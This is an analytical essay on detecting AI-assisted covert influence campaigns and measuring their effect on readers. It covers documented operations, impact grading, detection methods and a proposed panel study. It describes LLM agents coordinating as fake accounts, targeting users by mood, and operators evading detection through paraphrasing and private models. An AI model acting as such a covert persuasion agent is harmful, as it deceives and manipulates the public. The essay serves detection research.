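A campaign that posts about AI does not necessarily use it. In August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Of these, 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy, including electricity prices and data-centre companies profiting at consumers' expense. DiResta and Nitzberg (2026), in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, mention no evidence that a language model wrote the posts or ran the accounts. One may have done so, but the announcement should not count as a documented use of AI.

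The 200 accounts are also only 0.1% of the bot farm, so the farm's total size is weak evidence of how much effort went into the data-centre debate. DiResta adds that a platform's technical records may show that a network operates from China without showing who runs it or whether the government directs it.

AI use is better established in a similar campaign that OpenAI had exposed two months earlier, because the operators used OpenAI's own model and the company could see their requests. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably in China, that asked ChatGPT in Chinese for posts criticising American data centres, written as if by Americans from various backgrounds. The shared subject does not establish that the same people ran the accounts X found in August.

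The news site CyberScoop noted that OpenAI has an interest in this debate, since it wants to build data centres in the United States. It also noted that OpenAI did not claim that foreign propaganda was driving Americans' opposition. There was little evidence that the campaign had attracted much attention outside its own network.

### How investigators grade impact

Both Anthropic and OpenAI use the Breakout Scale, which grades an operation from 1 to 6 by how far its content spreads. In Category 1, the content stays within one community on one platform. OpenAI describes Category 2 as activity on several platforms with no evidence that real people picked it up or shared it widely. The operation run by the Russian speaker in the Central African Republic reached Category 4 because a radio station broadcast the material every day and local news outlets carried it.

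Investigators assign a grade by looking for copies of the content on other platforms and for reactions from people outside the network. OpenAI gave an Iranian operation a 1 because its typical tweets got between 150 and 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. Follower counts are weaker evidence. In another case, OpenAI found an X account with 17,000 followers that had tweeted for three days in 2014 and then stopped for almost a decade, which suggests that the operators had taken over someone else's account and its followers.

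Assigning these grades takes judgement. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a 3 because matching videos had appeared on several channels and platforms, though it reported no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. By OpenAI's description of the grades, that would be a 2. Two operations may therefore differ by one grade because their investigators applied the scale differently.

The scale also doesn't measure what people felt or believed. If a thousand Bolivians had forwarded the water recording to friends as a joke, it would have spread further and could have received a higher grade. A campaign that stayed in one small forum and frightened half its members would remain in Category 1. Anthropic wrote that the Kenyan operation failed to "reach or influence any real people", but the claim about influence requires evidence about people, which the grade doesn't include.

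The Iranian exiles' operation got a 2 because its material went out through the group's own channels and supporting accounts. Such a low grade can leave out a lot, because a private chat with a supposed friend may influence someone far more than a tweet does. In the persuasion experiments, whole conversations moved people more than single messages. OpenAI acknowledged a similar gap in the case with the 17,000 followers. It put the public part of that operation at the low end of Category 2 but said it had too little evidence to assess the covert part, which involved deceiving people directly.

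### Two readings of the low grades

On one reading, campaigns that use AI mostly fail. No operation in OpenAI's first report rose above Category 2, according to The Decoder, and few have since. Anthropic likewise found that most of the content it discovered drew little or no authentic engagement. The widest reach came through state media, which already had radio stations, television channels and an audience. If the hard part of an influence operation is getting attention, using AI to write more posts doesn't solve it. DiResta likewise cautioned against treating effort as evidence of impact in the campaigns of 2022, most of whose tweets got no likes.

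The public record may consist largely of clumsy campaigns. The fox8 operators posted ChatGPT's refusals, DC Weekly published its model's notes, and the Iranian operators repeatedly told Claude where they worked. A careful operator would avoid these mistakes, or run an openly available model on private computers, where no provider could see the requests.

A record of only the campaigns that were exposed could understate how often campaigns find an audience. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80 of 100 campaigns are clumsy and 20 are careful, and that half of the careful ones find a real audience but none of the clumsy ones do. If investigators catch half of the clumsy campaigns but only one in 20 of the careful ones, they will expose about 41 campaigns, 40 of them clumsy. On average, only about 1% of the exposed campaigns would have found an audience, compared with 10% of all campaigns.

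Anthropic banned several operators before they could build an audience, so their low engagement does not show how they would have done if left alone. The company says it can no longer observe an operation directly once the content is live, and then relies on public sources and other companies. Those sources can miss people who read a post without reacting. If 1,000 accounts each posted ten tweets a day, and each tweet got 250 views but no likes, the campaign would still collect 2.5 million views a day. It would matter a great deal how many of those views came from people rather than other bots.

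A campaign can hide its use of AI much more easily than its messages. To change the views of millions of people on X, its posts have to appear in millions of feeds, where journalists, researchers and the platform may notice them. A huge undetected success is therefore less likely than a small one, though campaigns that use private chats or many small networks are harder to notice.

The two October campaigns were more elaborate than most earlier cases and reached further, as would be expected if the early record over-represented clumsy campaigns. But they relied on human employees, real publications and forged recordings, and used AI mostly for support work. No documented case yet shows a network of AI-written accounts on X winning a large audience by itself, and none of the investigations compared the feelings or opinions of people who saw a campaign with those of similar people who did not.

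## What generated text and automated accounts change in the measurement

Most studies of coordinated accounts on Twitter follow four steps. Researchers find the accounts, treat everyone else as organic, work out which users had contact with the accounts and when, and score what those users posted afterwards. Researchers developed these steps when people wrote nearly all posts, and AI affects each step differently.

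### Finding accounts when the wording varies

Human-run campaigns have been fairly easy to spot, partly because the workers they hire don't care about the cause. According to *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, many of these workers put little time into giving each account its own personality or habits. A language model can reword a post for every account with almost no effort, but the accounts still have to push the same message.

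Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, had ChatGPT paraphrase posts that accounts had copied word for word in two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about covid. The vocabulary became 44% more varied, while similarity in meaning fell by only about 7%. Methods that compare meaning should therefore be much less affected by paraphrasing than methods that match text.

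Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested this in *TeleTwin* with invented campaigns, so they knew which channels took part. They used real posts from up to 195 channels on Telegram, an app where channels broadcast to subscribers, during the wars in Gaza and Iran in mid-2025. They then added 5 to 20 fake channels. A language model wrote the posts for these, some about everyday topics and some pushing a fictional claim.

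A search for identical text perfectly identified campaigns whose channels copied the same wording, but did no better than chance when each channel had its own wording. Searches for shared links and for synchronised posting worked only on campaigns that shared links or synchronised their posts. Comparing the meaning of posts worked on every campaign whose channels pushed the claim four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But when the channels pushed a vague claim once a day, the ten channels ranked most suspicious included an average of one campaign member or fewer.

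A study that finds accounts by comparing meaning will therefore mostly measure the effects of loud campaigns. Lowering the threshold catches more campaign members but also flags more genuine channels. To catch 80% of the members of the campaign that was hardest to detect, the researchers had to flag 17% of the genuine channels. This included 30% of the channels offering "alternative" views of geopolitics and 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels, but none of the eight Israeli ones. If researchers then measured the effect of contact with the flagged channels, much of the result would describe the audiences of a few political communities.

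Generated text can also leave traces, such as leaked prompt instructions and repeated text. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) uses these to reconstruct how one AI-driven campaign produced its material. Such traces help identify careless operators, so a sample found this way over-represents them, as does the public record of exposed campaigns.

### Simulated campaigns without a human organiser

Shared wording matters less if AI accounts still amplify the same posts. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, using a simulated platform modelled on X. They ran the simulation ten times, for 50 rounds each, with 50 users all run by the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The others played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users, and half of them shared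 the campaign's politics.

The researchers compared three versions of the campaign. In the first, the agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also held a private discussion every five rounds, after which a separate agent ranked their proposals and sent back a common strategy.

| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Shared strategy | Ordinary agents |
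|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 | – |
| Similarity in meaning between agents' posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.64 |
| Similarity in which posts agents re-shared | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

Even the agents that knew only their goal were much more alike in what they re-shared than ordinary agents were. A larger run with 500 agents, 100 of them in the campaign, gave similar figures for re-sharing (0.28, 0.32 and 0.40). So a similarity network built from retweets could still detect a campaign with no human organiser, at least if its agents behave like these. Researchers also can't infer from tight coordination between accounts that anyone planned it.

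Orlando and colleagues conclude that simply telling agents who their teammates are produces nearly as much coordination as letting them agree on a strategy. But the researchers also ordered the agents to coordinate with those teammates and told them that "Coordination is not optional". The version in which agents knew their goal but not their teammates is better evidence of coordination arising by itself, although those agents also knew they belonged to an orchestrated campaign.

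The last row of the table comes from a simulation in which the ordinary users were also language models, so it does not measure influence on people. The researchers say the results compare types of campaign and do not estimate real-world impact. The simulated platform had no moderation, and the campaign made up a larger share of users than a real one would.

### From single posts to campaigns

Researchers can also start by checking whether AI wrote each post. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, mixed GPT-written messages into real streams of posts and tried several detectors. A classifier based on the language model RoBERTa did best. Grouping the detected messages by user, time and topic then clearly recovered the artificial campaigns. In real posts from the 2024 US presidential election, the same method showed growing amounts of AI-generated content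 and coordinated activity.

Grouping posts by account helps because a detector makes many mistakes on single posts. Suppose, for illustration, that AI wrote 2% of posts, and a detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the posts that people wrote. People would then have written about three quarters of the flagged posts. But if each account had 20 posts, the detector would flag about 16 from a fully automated account and about 1 from a human one, making the two easy to tell apart.

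The calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, but a person who uses AI to tidy up all her posts might have most of them flagged. If thousands of people do this during a presidential debate, their flagged posts will also cluster by time and topic. The growth that Grimme found in 2024 could therefore come partly from ordinary people who had started writing with AI.

### Identifying operators by what they do

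Behaviour may be a better guide than text. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, analysed 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the IRA. They recorded whether each user started a thread, commented on a post or replied to another comment, and what response the user had recently received. From this they estimated each user's policy, or how likely the user was to take each action in each situation.

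A classifier using these policies reached a median F1 of 0.949, compared with 0.912 for one using the text of the posts. With only the first three actions of each account, the best behavioural method scored 0.914 and the text method 0.742, largely because IRA accounts often began by starting several threads in a row, while new organic users usually began by replying to others.

This habit may not carry over to AI-run accounts. The IRA accounts mostly broadcast and rarely replied to anyone, whereas a language model can hold thousands of conversations at once. The method consistently missed three of the 99 accounts, and all three mainly replied to people. An agent built for conversation might look more like those three than like the other 96. (The researchers found no clear signs of propaganda in the three accounts, so Reddit may have listed them by mistake.)

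Some detectors combine text with behaviour. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turned each account's history into a string of letters representing original posts, retweets and replies, then measured how much the string could be compressed, because repetitive behaviour compresses well. It also used AI-text detector scores and profile information, and was 98.46% and 97.50% accurate on two datasets. One dataset came from the carelessly run fox8 botnet and the other from a simulation, so neither result shows how well the system would find a new and more careful campaign.

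Once researchers have identified the coordinated accounts, they can measure amplification without analysing the text of the posts. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, built networks of who had retweeted whom and simulated how far a message would spread from the coordinated accounts. They compared this with the spread from equal numbers of random accounts and of accounts at the network's core. In several state operations, the coordinated accounts spread messages at least as far as the core accounts did, but in the 2019 British election they had little influence.

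This approach should work just as well for AI-written posts. But the simulation gives every link the same chance of passing on a message, so it measures how well placed the accounts were, not whether their posts persuaded or upset anyone, or how far a message would have spread without them.

### Ordinary users who write with AI

Many real people now use AI to write their posts. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts, written by 420,288 authors between June 2025 and February 2026, for signs of AI writing or editing. On average, these posts scored 0.91 SD higher than posts from 2012 to 2022. An author's AI-assisted posts also tended to get slightly more reactions and comments than their other posts, so people have an incentive to keep using AI.

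The figures may not transfer to political posts on X. Among LinkedIn authors, the 20% who used AI most wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for the 20% who used it least. The study also excluded posts of fewer than 50 words because they give the detector too little text to score, and most tweets are shorter than that.

Election campaigns that operate openly increasingly use generative AI without disclosing it, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), so even in politics, AI text is not a sign of a covert operation. A researcher who treated AI-written posts as the influence campaign and all other posts as organic would wrongly count some candidates' staff and many members of the public as part of the influence campaign.

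Widespread AI writing could also make ordinary users resemble one another. Antonakaki and Ioannidis simulated a version of Telegram in which a language model ran both the ordinary channels and the campaign. By their measure of similarity in meaning, the typical simulated channel looked about 40 times as coordinated as the typical real one. The method that had found the loud campaigns among real channels did only slightly better than chance in the simulation. This is an extreme case, because every channel used the same model and reacted to the same news. Real people use different models and have their own things to say, but campaigns will still stand out less as people leave more of their writing to AI.

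The opposite mistake is to count AI agents as people. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) warns that several groups could run agents on the same platform without anyone noticing. It cites research in which people correctly told AI text from human text only 50% to 52% of the time. Undetected agents affect an estimate differently depending on where they are.

Suppose a study treats 1,000 accounts that had contact with a campaign as ordinary users, but 50 of them are the campaign's own agents. If the operator tells the agents to sound angrier and their average anger score rises by 0.40, the group's average rises by 0.02 even if none of the real people changed. Now suppose that contact does raise real people's anger scores by 0.10, but 40% of the comparison group has had contact with undetected agents. The estimated effect shrinks to 0.06.

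Some of this contact happens outside X. *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (Javaid, 2026) describes bots that political campaigns have taught to sound like a candidate and that hold personalised text-message conversations with voters. A voter could talk to one every day and still count as having had no contact in a study based on X.

A detector might also mistake the people a campaign has influenced for members of it. In one run of the simulated Telegram, 15 ordinary channels repeated a campaign's claim in their own words, and the detector flagged 11 of them as campaign channels. It also flagged about half of the other 105 ordinary channels, so this is only a weak sign that influenced channels are more likely to be flagged. Removing influenced channels from the organic group would remove some of the strongest evidence of influence.

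### Contact that depends on the user's mood

Human-run state campaigns mostly followed scripts, as Ferrara found in seven operations. This helps researchers, because a scripted account's posts do not depend on how a particular reader felt the day before. An AI agent could read a user's posts, decide whether to answer her, and base its next message on her response.

When the agents in the simulation by Orlando and colleagues discussed strategy, they repeatedly proposed finding users outside the group who were already talking about related topics. In the documented campaigns, operators have mostly used AI for writing and translation, although the people who impersonated an Iranian activist used it in live conversations.

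Suppose an agent looks for people who are getting angrier about immigration. One user's anger score is already rising by 0.05 a week for reasons unrelated to the agent. The agent replies to her after week 2, which permanently raises her score by 0.02. Her score is higher again in week 3, so the agent sends another reply, which adds another 0.02.

| Week | Her anger without the agent | Her anger with the agent |
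|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Her average rises from 0.325 before contact to 0.455 after it, but the agent caused only 0.03 of this 0.13 rise. Subtracting the change among users whose anger was steady would not remove the other 0.10, because their change is zero.

The user's anger in week 3 is partly a result of the agent's first reply and also the reason for its second, which makes it hard to choose a comparison. If a researcher matches her with someone who also scored 0.42 in week 3 but had no contact with the agent, the comparison leaves out the 0.02 that the first reply added. If the researcher ignores week 3, the comparison is between a user the agent kept replying to and people it had no reason to reply to.

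Doctors create the same problem when they give more of a drug to patients who are getting worse. Statisticians can deal with it by weighting patients according to how likely each was to receive the drug, given their medical history up to that point. Using this method on an AI agent would require a record of everything it reacted to, and some chance that similar users did not get a reply.

An agent that stops replying to people who calm down can make repeated contact seem to have a strong effect. For example, the anger of 1,000 users might rise or fall by 0.1 each week at random, whatever anyone writes to them. The agent contacts all of them once and then, each week, replies again only to those whose anger has just risen. About 250 people get a third reply, and by then their anger has risen by 0.2. A researcher who compared users by number of contacts, as Dey and colleagues did in the Gaza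 study, would see anger rise with each reply.

The bias can also go the other way. If the agent replies to single angry posts, regression to the mean will make its replies seem calming. Without knowing how the agent picks its targets, researchers can't tell whether a before-and-after comparison gives an estimate that is too high or too low.

A placebo test still helps in some cases. In the example of the angry user, a test with a pretend contact date after week 1 would show a rise of 0.05 before the agent had written anything, which should warn the researcher. The test would give no such warning if the user had been calm until she lost her job one morning and the agent answered her first angry post within minutes.

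Personalised contact also changes what a study measures. Everyone who read a particular IRA tweet read the same words, whereas an AI agent may flatter one user and insult another. The average effect across these users is the effect of being targeted by that agent with those instructions. It may not apply to the next campaign, or even to the same campaign after the operator switches to a newer model.

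### Scoring generated posts and replies

Emotion classifiers may misread AI-written posts. Alsadhan (2026), in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, had six language models write 60,000 tweets expressing ten emotions. Classifiers trained on human writing did poorly on the generated tweets, and vice versa. Part of the failure may come from instructing the models not to name the emotion or use a direct synonym, since people often write that they are angry or sad.

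*DSIPA* (2026) found that when a language model rewrote texts in a neutral tone, the sentiment of human texts changed considerably, while that of AI-generated texts stayed more stable. This is another reason not to assume that an anger score of 0.6 means the same for both kinds of text, though it doesn't show which emotion scores are wrong.

Generated text is most likely to distort comparisons between a campaign's posts and the public's. If a language model had written one group's posts in the Gaza study, some of the gap in anger between coordinated and organic users could have come from the classifier scoring generated and human text differently. Comparing a user's posts with their own earlier ones avoids this problem, as long as the user hasn't started writing with AI in the meantime.

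If a user has started writing with AI, the change in her sentiment scores may be small but still matter. In the LinkedIn data, an increase of 0.1 in a post's AI score was associated with a fall in sentiment of 0.004 standard deviations (SD). If the relationship is linear, going from no AI to fully generated posts would correspond to a fall of about 0.04 SD. That is twice the size of the largest effects in Facebook's experiment on emotional posts, which were about 0.02 SD.

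Post counts are an even less reliable outcome. Wu and colleagues split each author's posting history in half and found that authors whose use of AI had clearly risen posted 10.7% more often in the second half, while those whose use had barely changed posted 5.7% less often. AI may have made posting easier, or people who wanted to post more may have turned to AI. Either way, anyone running a study like the one by Dutta and colleagues, which found that users tweeted more after contact with the IRA, would now have to check whether contacted users had also taken up AI.

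Replies and retweets may come from other automated agents. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reports a company's estimate that as many as one in four replies on X came from inauthentic accounts in some periods during Georgia's race for governor. The figure depends on how the company classified accounts, and a person may still operate an inauthentic account. But if some of those accounts are automated, a campaign's reply count could rise without more people replying.

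Retweet counts can also miss influence. In the two simulated Telegram runs with a paraphrased campaign, ordinary channels forwarded the campaign's posts only two to five times, but published 46 and 31 posts of their own that restated its claims. When no ordinary channel followed the campaign, none restated its claims. The channels were language models, which may be more likely than people to repeat what they have just read. If people do the same, researchers measuring adoption will need to search for restated claims as well as retweets.

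Adoption rates from older campaigns may not apply either. In an experiment with 1,200 people, Dash and colleagues found that those who had seen copied campaign posts were less willing than a control group to share one. Those who had seen AI paraphrases were not significantly less willing than the control group. But the copy and paraphrase groups did not differ significantly from each other, so it is unclear whether rewording makes people more willing to share.

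### Which steps still work

| Step | Carries over | Needs repair | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the accounts | Networks of shared retweets; lists from platforms that can see sign-up and connection data | Comparing meaning, with errors checked for each political group; behavioural methods, retrained on AI-run accounts | Matching identical text; treating AI writing as proof of a campaign |
| Defining organic users | Samples of people whose identity researchers have checked | Estimates recalculated for different assumed numbers of hidden agents | Counting every unflagged account as a person |
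| Defining contact | Placebo dates, where the user's mood changed gradually | Methods that allow for contact based on earlier behaviour, if researchers know what the agent reacted to | Simple before-and-after comparisons; treating the number of contacts as a dose |
| Scoring outcomes | Asking known people how they feel | Emotion classifiers tested separately on human, AI-edited and generated posts | Raw counts of replies as a measure of human response |

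Better detection would solve much of the problem of finding accounts and defining organic users, but not the problem of selective contact. Even with a complete list of a campaign's agents, a researcher would still be comparing people the agents had targeted with people they had not.

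## A study that could measure the effect

AI companies and platforms usually announce a campaign after they have banned its operators. By then it is too late to ask people how they felt before they saw the posts. Researchers would therefore have to set up a panel of users first and wait for a campaign to reach it.

### A panel that starts before the campaign

Suppose researchers recruit a large panel of X users in one country who agree to install a browser extension. The extension records which posts appear on each person's screen and for how long. Several times a week, it also shows a short question in the feed, such as how angry or sad the person feels at that moment on a scale from 0 to 100. Piccardi and colleagues used similar questions in their reranking experiment. Once a month, participants complete a longer survey in which they rate each party from 0 to 100, a measure of affective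 polarisation.

Months later, an AI company bans an operator and gives the researchers a list of the X accounts that posted text from the company's model. The company may not know everywhere the text ended up, so X would ideally confirm the list. The researchers then search the stored feeds for those accounts. A person's first contact is the first time a post from one of these accounts stayed on her screen for, say, one second. Neither she nor the researchers knew about the campaign when she answered the questions, so knowing about it can't have influenced her answers.

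If no company shares a list, the researchers could use one from outside investigators. *From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026) attributes at least 62 accounts to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Accounts in the network posed as people in Texas, Chile, Scotland, England and Ireland. But 62 accounts may reach very few members of any panel.

The researchers next match each contacted person with people who had no contact but who support the same party, are about as interested in politics and spend about as much time on X. Before the contact, the matches' feeds should have contained about as much hostile political content. Their anger should also have followed a similar course over the previous two months, which limits regression to the mean. The researchers assign each match the contacted person's date of contact. If an AI agent chose whom to reply to based on their mood, the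 researchers should also match people on their last survey answer before the agent's reply.

Before anyone sees the list, the researchers publish their choice of two main outcomes: average anger in the week after first contact, and warmth towards the other party a month after it. They also choose the placebo dates in advance. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) shows why placebo dates matter. It reran its whole analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT's release, when the chatbot could not have had an effect, and found "effects" as large as the published ones because the communities it compared were already on different trends.

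A placebo test in the panel would move everyone's contact date back by the same number of months. A year of answers before the campaign allows about ten such dates, since each needs two months of answers before it and one month after. If contact had no effect and the design had no bias, the real estimate would still be the largest of the 11 estimates about one time in 11. Ten placebo dates therefore cannot establish an effect, though they can expose a bad design.

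### How many people it would take

The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of finding an effect of d standard deviations (SD) at the usual 5% significance level, is

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ d)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD requires about 6,270 people per group, and detecting one of 0.02 SD, as in Facebook's experiment, requires about 39,200.

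Most members of a panel will never have contact with the campaign. In Bail and colleagues' 2017 panel, 44 people had their first contact in the month between surveys. They were 3.8% of the people in the main analysis and 3.6% of everyone in the first survey. At a rate of 3.7%, a study would need a panel of about 170,000 to find 6,270 contacted people.

| Assumptions | Contacted people | Panel, if 3.7% have contact |
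|---|---|---|
| Effect of 0.05 SD, one match per contacted person | 6,270 | 170,000 |
| Same, with four matches each | 3,920 | 106,000 |
| Same as the first row, but a person's answers before and after correlate at 0.8 | 2,510 | 68,000 |
| Same as the first row, but only 60% of flagged accounts belong to the campaign | 17,400 | 471,000 |
| Effect of 0.02 SD, one match each | 39,200 | 1,060,000 |

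Adding more matches for each contacted person takes almost no extra work, because the panel already contains far more people without contact than with it. Matches beyond the first few add little precision, since most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the contacted group.

The first row assumes that changes in people's answers vary as much as the answers themselves, which is true when the answers before and after correlate at 0.5. Ratings of the other party probably correlate more strongly. If they correlate at 0.8, the changes have only 40% of the variance of the answers, and the study needs 40% as many people as in the first row. A single answer about anger is probably less stable, so the extension should ask several times a week and the researchers should average the answers.

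If each contacted person had four matches and the correlation were 0.8, the study would need about 1,570 contacted people and a panel of about 42,000. Appel and colleagues studied a larger group, 72,962 volunteers, but they had Meta's help.

Mistakes in the list of accounts make the measured effect smaller, so the study needs a larger sample. Suppose that only 60% of the flagged accounts are coordinated, that each contacted person met one flagged account, and that the other 40% had no effect on anyone. A true effect of 0.05 SD would then be measured as 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 SD, and the sample would have to be (1 ÷ 0.6)² ≈ 2.8 times as large. A confirmed list from X or an AI company would therefore help the study more than tens of thousands of extra volunteers.

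The contact rate of 3.7% may be too high. It comes from a well-funded operation that had been running for years, and most of the documented AI campaigns reached few people. In Appel and colleagues' study, only two of the 49 networks reached even 0.7% of the volunteers. At that rate, finding 6,270 contacted people would require a panel of about 900,000. But the 3.7% counts mostly deliberate acts such as retweets, and many more people would have had a post on their screens. Seeing a post probably has a smaller effect, so counting everyone who saw one could make it easier to find enough participants without making the study more likely to detect an effect.

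Researchers could pool several campaigns, but a campaign that calmed people would then cancel out one that angered them. Recruiting heavy users who follow politics closely may work better. If 15% of them had contact with a campaign, a panel of about 42,000 would be enough even under the assumptions in the first row. The result would apply only to similar users, but they are also the people a campaign is most likely to reach.

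Dropout raises all these figures. In Stray and colleagues' feed experiment, about 40% of participants answered the final survey. At that rate, the panel of 170,000 would have to start with about 425,000 people.

The study would need slightly more people, about 6,850 per group, to have an 80% chance of ruling out effects larger than 0.05 SD in either direction if the true effect were zero.

### Bans, outages and takedowns

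Even if the two groups are well matched, they could differ in some way that nobody measured. An outside event that suddenly silenced the campaign would give the researchers a second test. If the posts had been making people angrier, anger should fall among those who had been seeing them, relative to everyone else. No published study appears to have used an AI company's ban or outage to measure how a campaign affected its readers, but several have used similar events to study related questions.

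The date an AI company bans an operator is promising because readers don't know about it. The ban must reduce the campaign's posts in people's feeds, and its timing must be unrelated to whatever else is affecting those people. The stored feeds would show whether the posts stopped. They might continue if the operator had scheduled weeks of posts in advance, opened another account or switched to an openly available model. The company may also have found the operator because the campaign became busier before an election, in which case the ban would come just as the election was stirring up the campaign's audience. And if the company also tips off X, X may remove the accounts that day, so the study would measure the effect of losing the accounts rather than the AI.

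Service outages happen at more random times but are very short. SMU, a university in Singapore, describes a study of eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. They lasted from 18 minutes to four hours and averaged about two hours. Trading on American stock exchanges fell significantly during the outages, and the researchers checked the news to make sure no other service had failed at the same time.

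A two-hour outage is long enough to affect traders but too short to affect a campaign's readers. Most people in Eady and colleagues' 2016 panel had at most about one IRA post in their feeds for every 290 two-hour periods, and even the most exposed 1% would have missed only about 12 posts during an outage. Operators can also keep posting through an outage by queuing posts or using a second model. An outage would be more useful for working out which accounts depend on a model, because their replies should stop when it does, but replies from ordinary people who write with the same model would stop too.

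Internet shutdowns last longer. The New Arab's *UK says pro-indy Scotland X accounts went silent as Iran cut net* (2026) relays a report in The Times that dozens of X accounts posing as Scottish nationalists stopped posting in early January 2026, after Iran restricted internet access. The Israeli security firm Cyabra had described a similar silence in June 2025 among more than 1,300 fake profiles. According to UK Defence Journal, that network stopped posting on 13 June and resumed 16 days later.

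A study of Scottish readers needs a shutdown that affected them only by silencing the accounts. The June 2025 shutdown is a poor test because the silence began with Israeli strikes on Iran, which were also major news in Scotland. The January 2026 shutdown is better because it came during unrest inside Iran, which probably mattered less to arguments about Scottish independence. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) dates that shutdown to 8–25 January and a second one to 1 March–26 May.

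The accounts may also return with a different message. After the June silence, the same personas began praising Iran and attacking the West, so a researcher who compared readers' moods before and after the silence would be comparing two different campaigns.

State operators may also stay online when the public loses its connection. Euronews (2026) reports that the accounts Murray and Linvill studied switched to posting pro-Iranian war footage after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February. The accounts were apparently still posting when the second shutdown began.

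Researchers also need to settle the list of accounts before the shutdown. If they label accounts Iranian because they went silent during it, the shutdown will appear to have silenced every Iranian account, whoever really ran them. Some real Scottish nationalists will also happen to stop posting in any given fortnight, and this method could mislabel them as Iranian. Angus Robertson, a minister in the Scottish government, had rejected earlier claims about Iranian bots as an attempt to smear supporters of independence.

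Researchers have used platform takedowns as natural experiments. On 31 October 2013, Twitter unexpectedly closed thousands of accounts that automatically retweeted Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In *Perceived Popularity and Online Political Dissent*, Morales (2019) analysed more than 200,000 tweets from the six months around that date. Tweets mentioning Maduro rose by an estimated 33%, and critical ones rose more. Likes for opposition leaders' tweets rose by 21% relative to likes for government leaders' tweets. Morales argues that critics felt freer to speak because Maduro suddenly looked less popular.

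This is some of the best evidence that automated accounts can change what ordinary users write, and it suggests they can do so without persuading anyone. But all the accounts disappeared on the same date, and Venezuela held local elections that December, so the political news was changing too. The study also measured what people were willing to say rather than how they felt.

When a takedown applies in some countries but not others, the unaffected countries provide a comparison group. Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues (2024), in *Censorship in Democracy*, studied the European Union's ban on the Russian state outlets Russia Today and Sputnik, which took effect on 2 March 2022. They compared English tweets about the war in Ukraine from five EU countries with tweets from Britain and Switzerland, which had not yet banned the outlets. They scored each tweet by whether its language was closer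 to that of Russian or Ukrainian officials.

Among users who had previously interacted with the outlets, pro-Russian slant fell by 63.1% of its earlier average. That percentage is hard to interpret because zero on the scale is the average tweet, so a change in standard deviations is clearer. The quarter of these users with the most pro-Russian tweets moved 0.15 SD away from the Russian side, relative to similar users outside the EU. The effect faded within days and was no longer distinguishable from zero by the second week. The most active sharers of pro-Russian material seem not to have cut back, and a few may have posted more to fill the gap the outlets left.

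Caesmann and colleagues left out countries bordering Russia or Ukraine because people there might have reacted differently to the war. Their study period ended after two weeks, when Britain adopted its own ban. Covert accounts would be harder to study this way because platforms normally remove them everywhere at once. Other accounts could also replace the removed ones, as may have happened in this study. If a second network doubled its output when the first disappeared, readers' feelings might not change even if both networks affected them.

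Takedowns can also upset people directly. *The Great Ban* (2024) found that when Reddit banned many communities at once, 15.6% of their core users left the site, and a minority of those who stayed became much more toxic. The users who left had been the most toxic, so average toxicity among the remaining users could fall even if nobody had changed. A panel that keeps surveying people after they leave X would avoid this problem. Readers are less likely to resent losing covert accounts they barely noticed, unless the platform announces the takedown.

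In November 2025, X began showing on each profile the country or region where the company believes the account operates. In *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be American, half of which X placed elsewhere. After the change, posting by the accounts with mismatched locations fell 13.1% relative to the others. The fall was 29.2% for accounts in Africa and 24.4% for those in Asia, but close to zero for those in Europe, where more of the owners may be Americans who had moved there. Engagement per post did not change detectably.

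The 13.1% cut in these accounts' posts is too small for the change to work as a natural experiment on readers. If the posts raised a reader's anger by 0.05 SD, removing 13.1% of them would lower it by about 0.0066 SD, assuming the effect is proportional. Detecting that would take about 365,000 people per group. A reader who checked a profile and learned that a supposed Texan was posting from abroad might also become angry about the deception, and that anger would show up in the study as an effect of seeing fewer posts. The accounts were also not necessarily part of a campaign. Before the change, they had posted more about scams and cryptocurrency than the other accounts but were no more partisan.

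### Access to posts, feeds and account lists

In 2023 Twitter withdrew its free research API, which let researchers collect posts in bulk, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Caesmann and colleagues lost access partway through their project and could not collect more data. Twitter's public archive of influence operations has also stopped growing, so researchers who want a confirmed list for a recent campaign on X have to ask a company for one.

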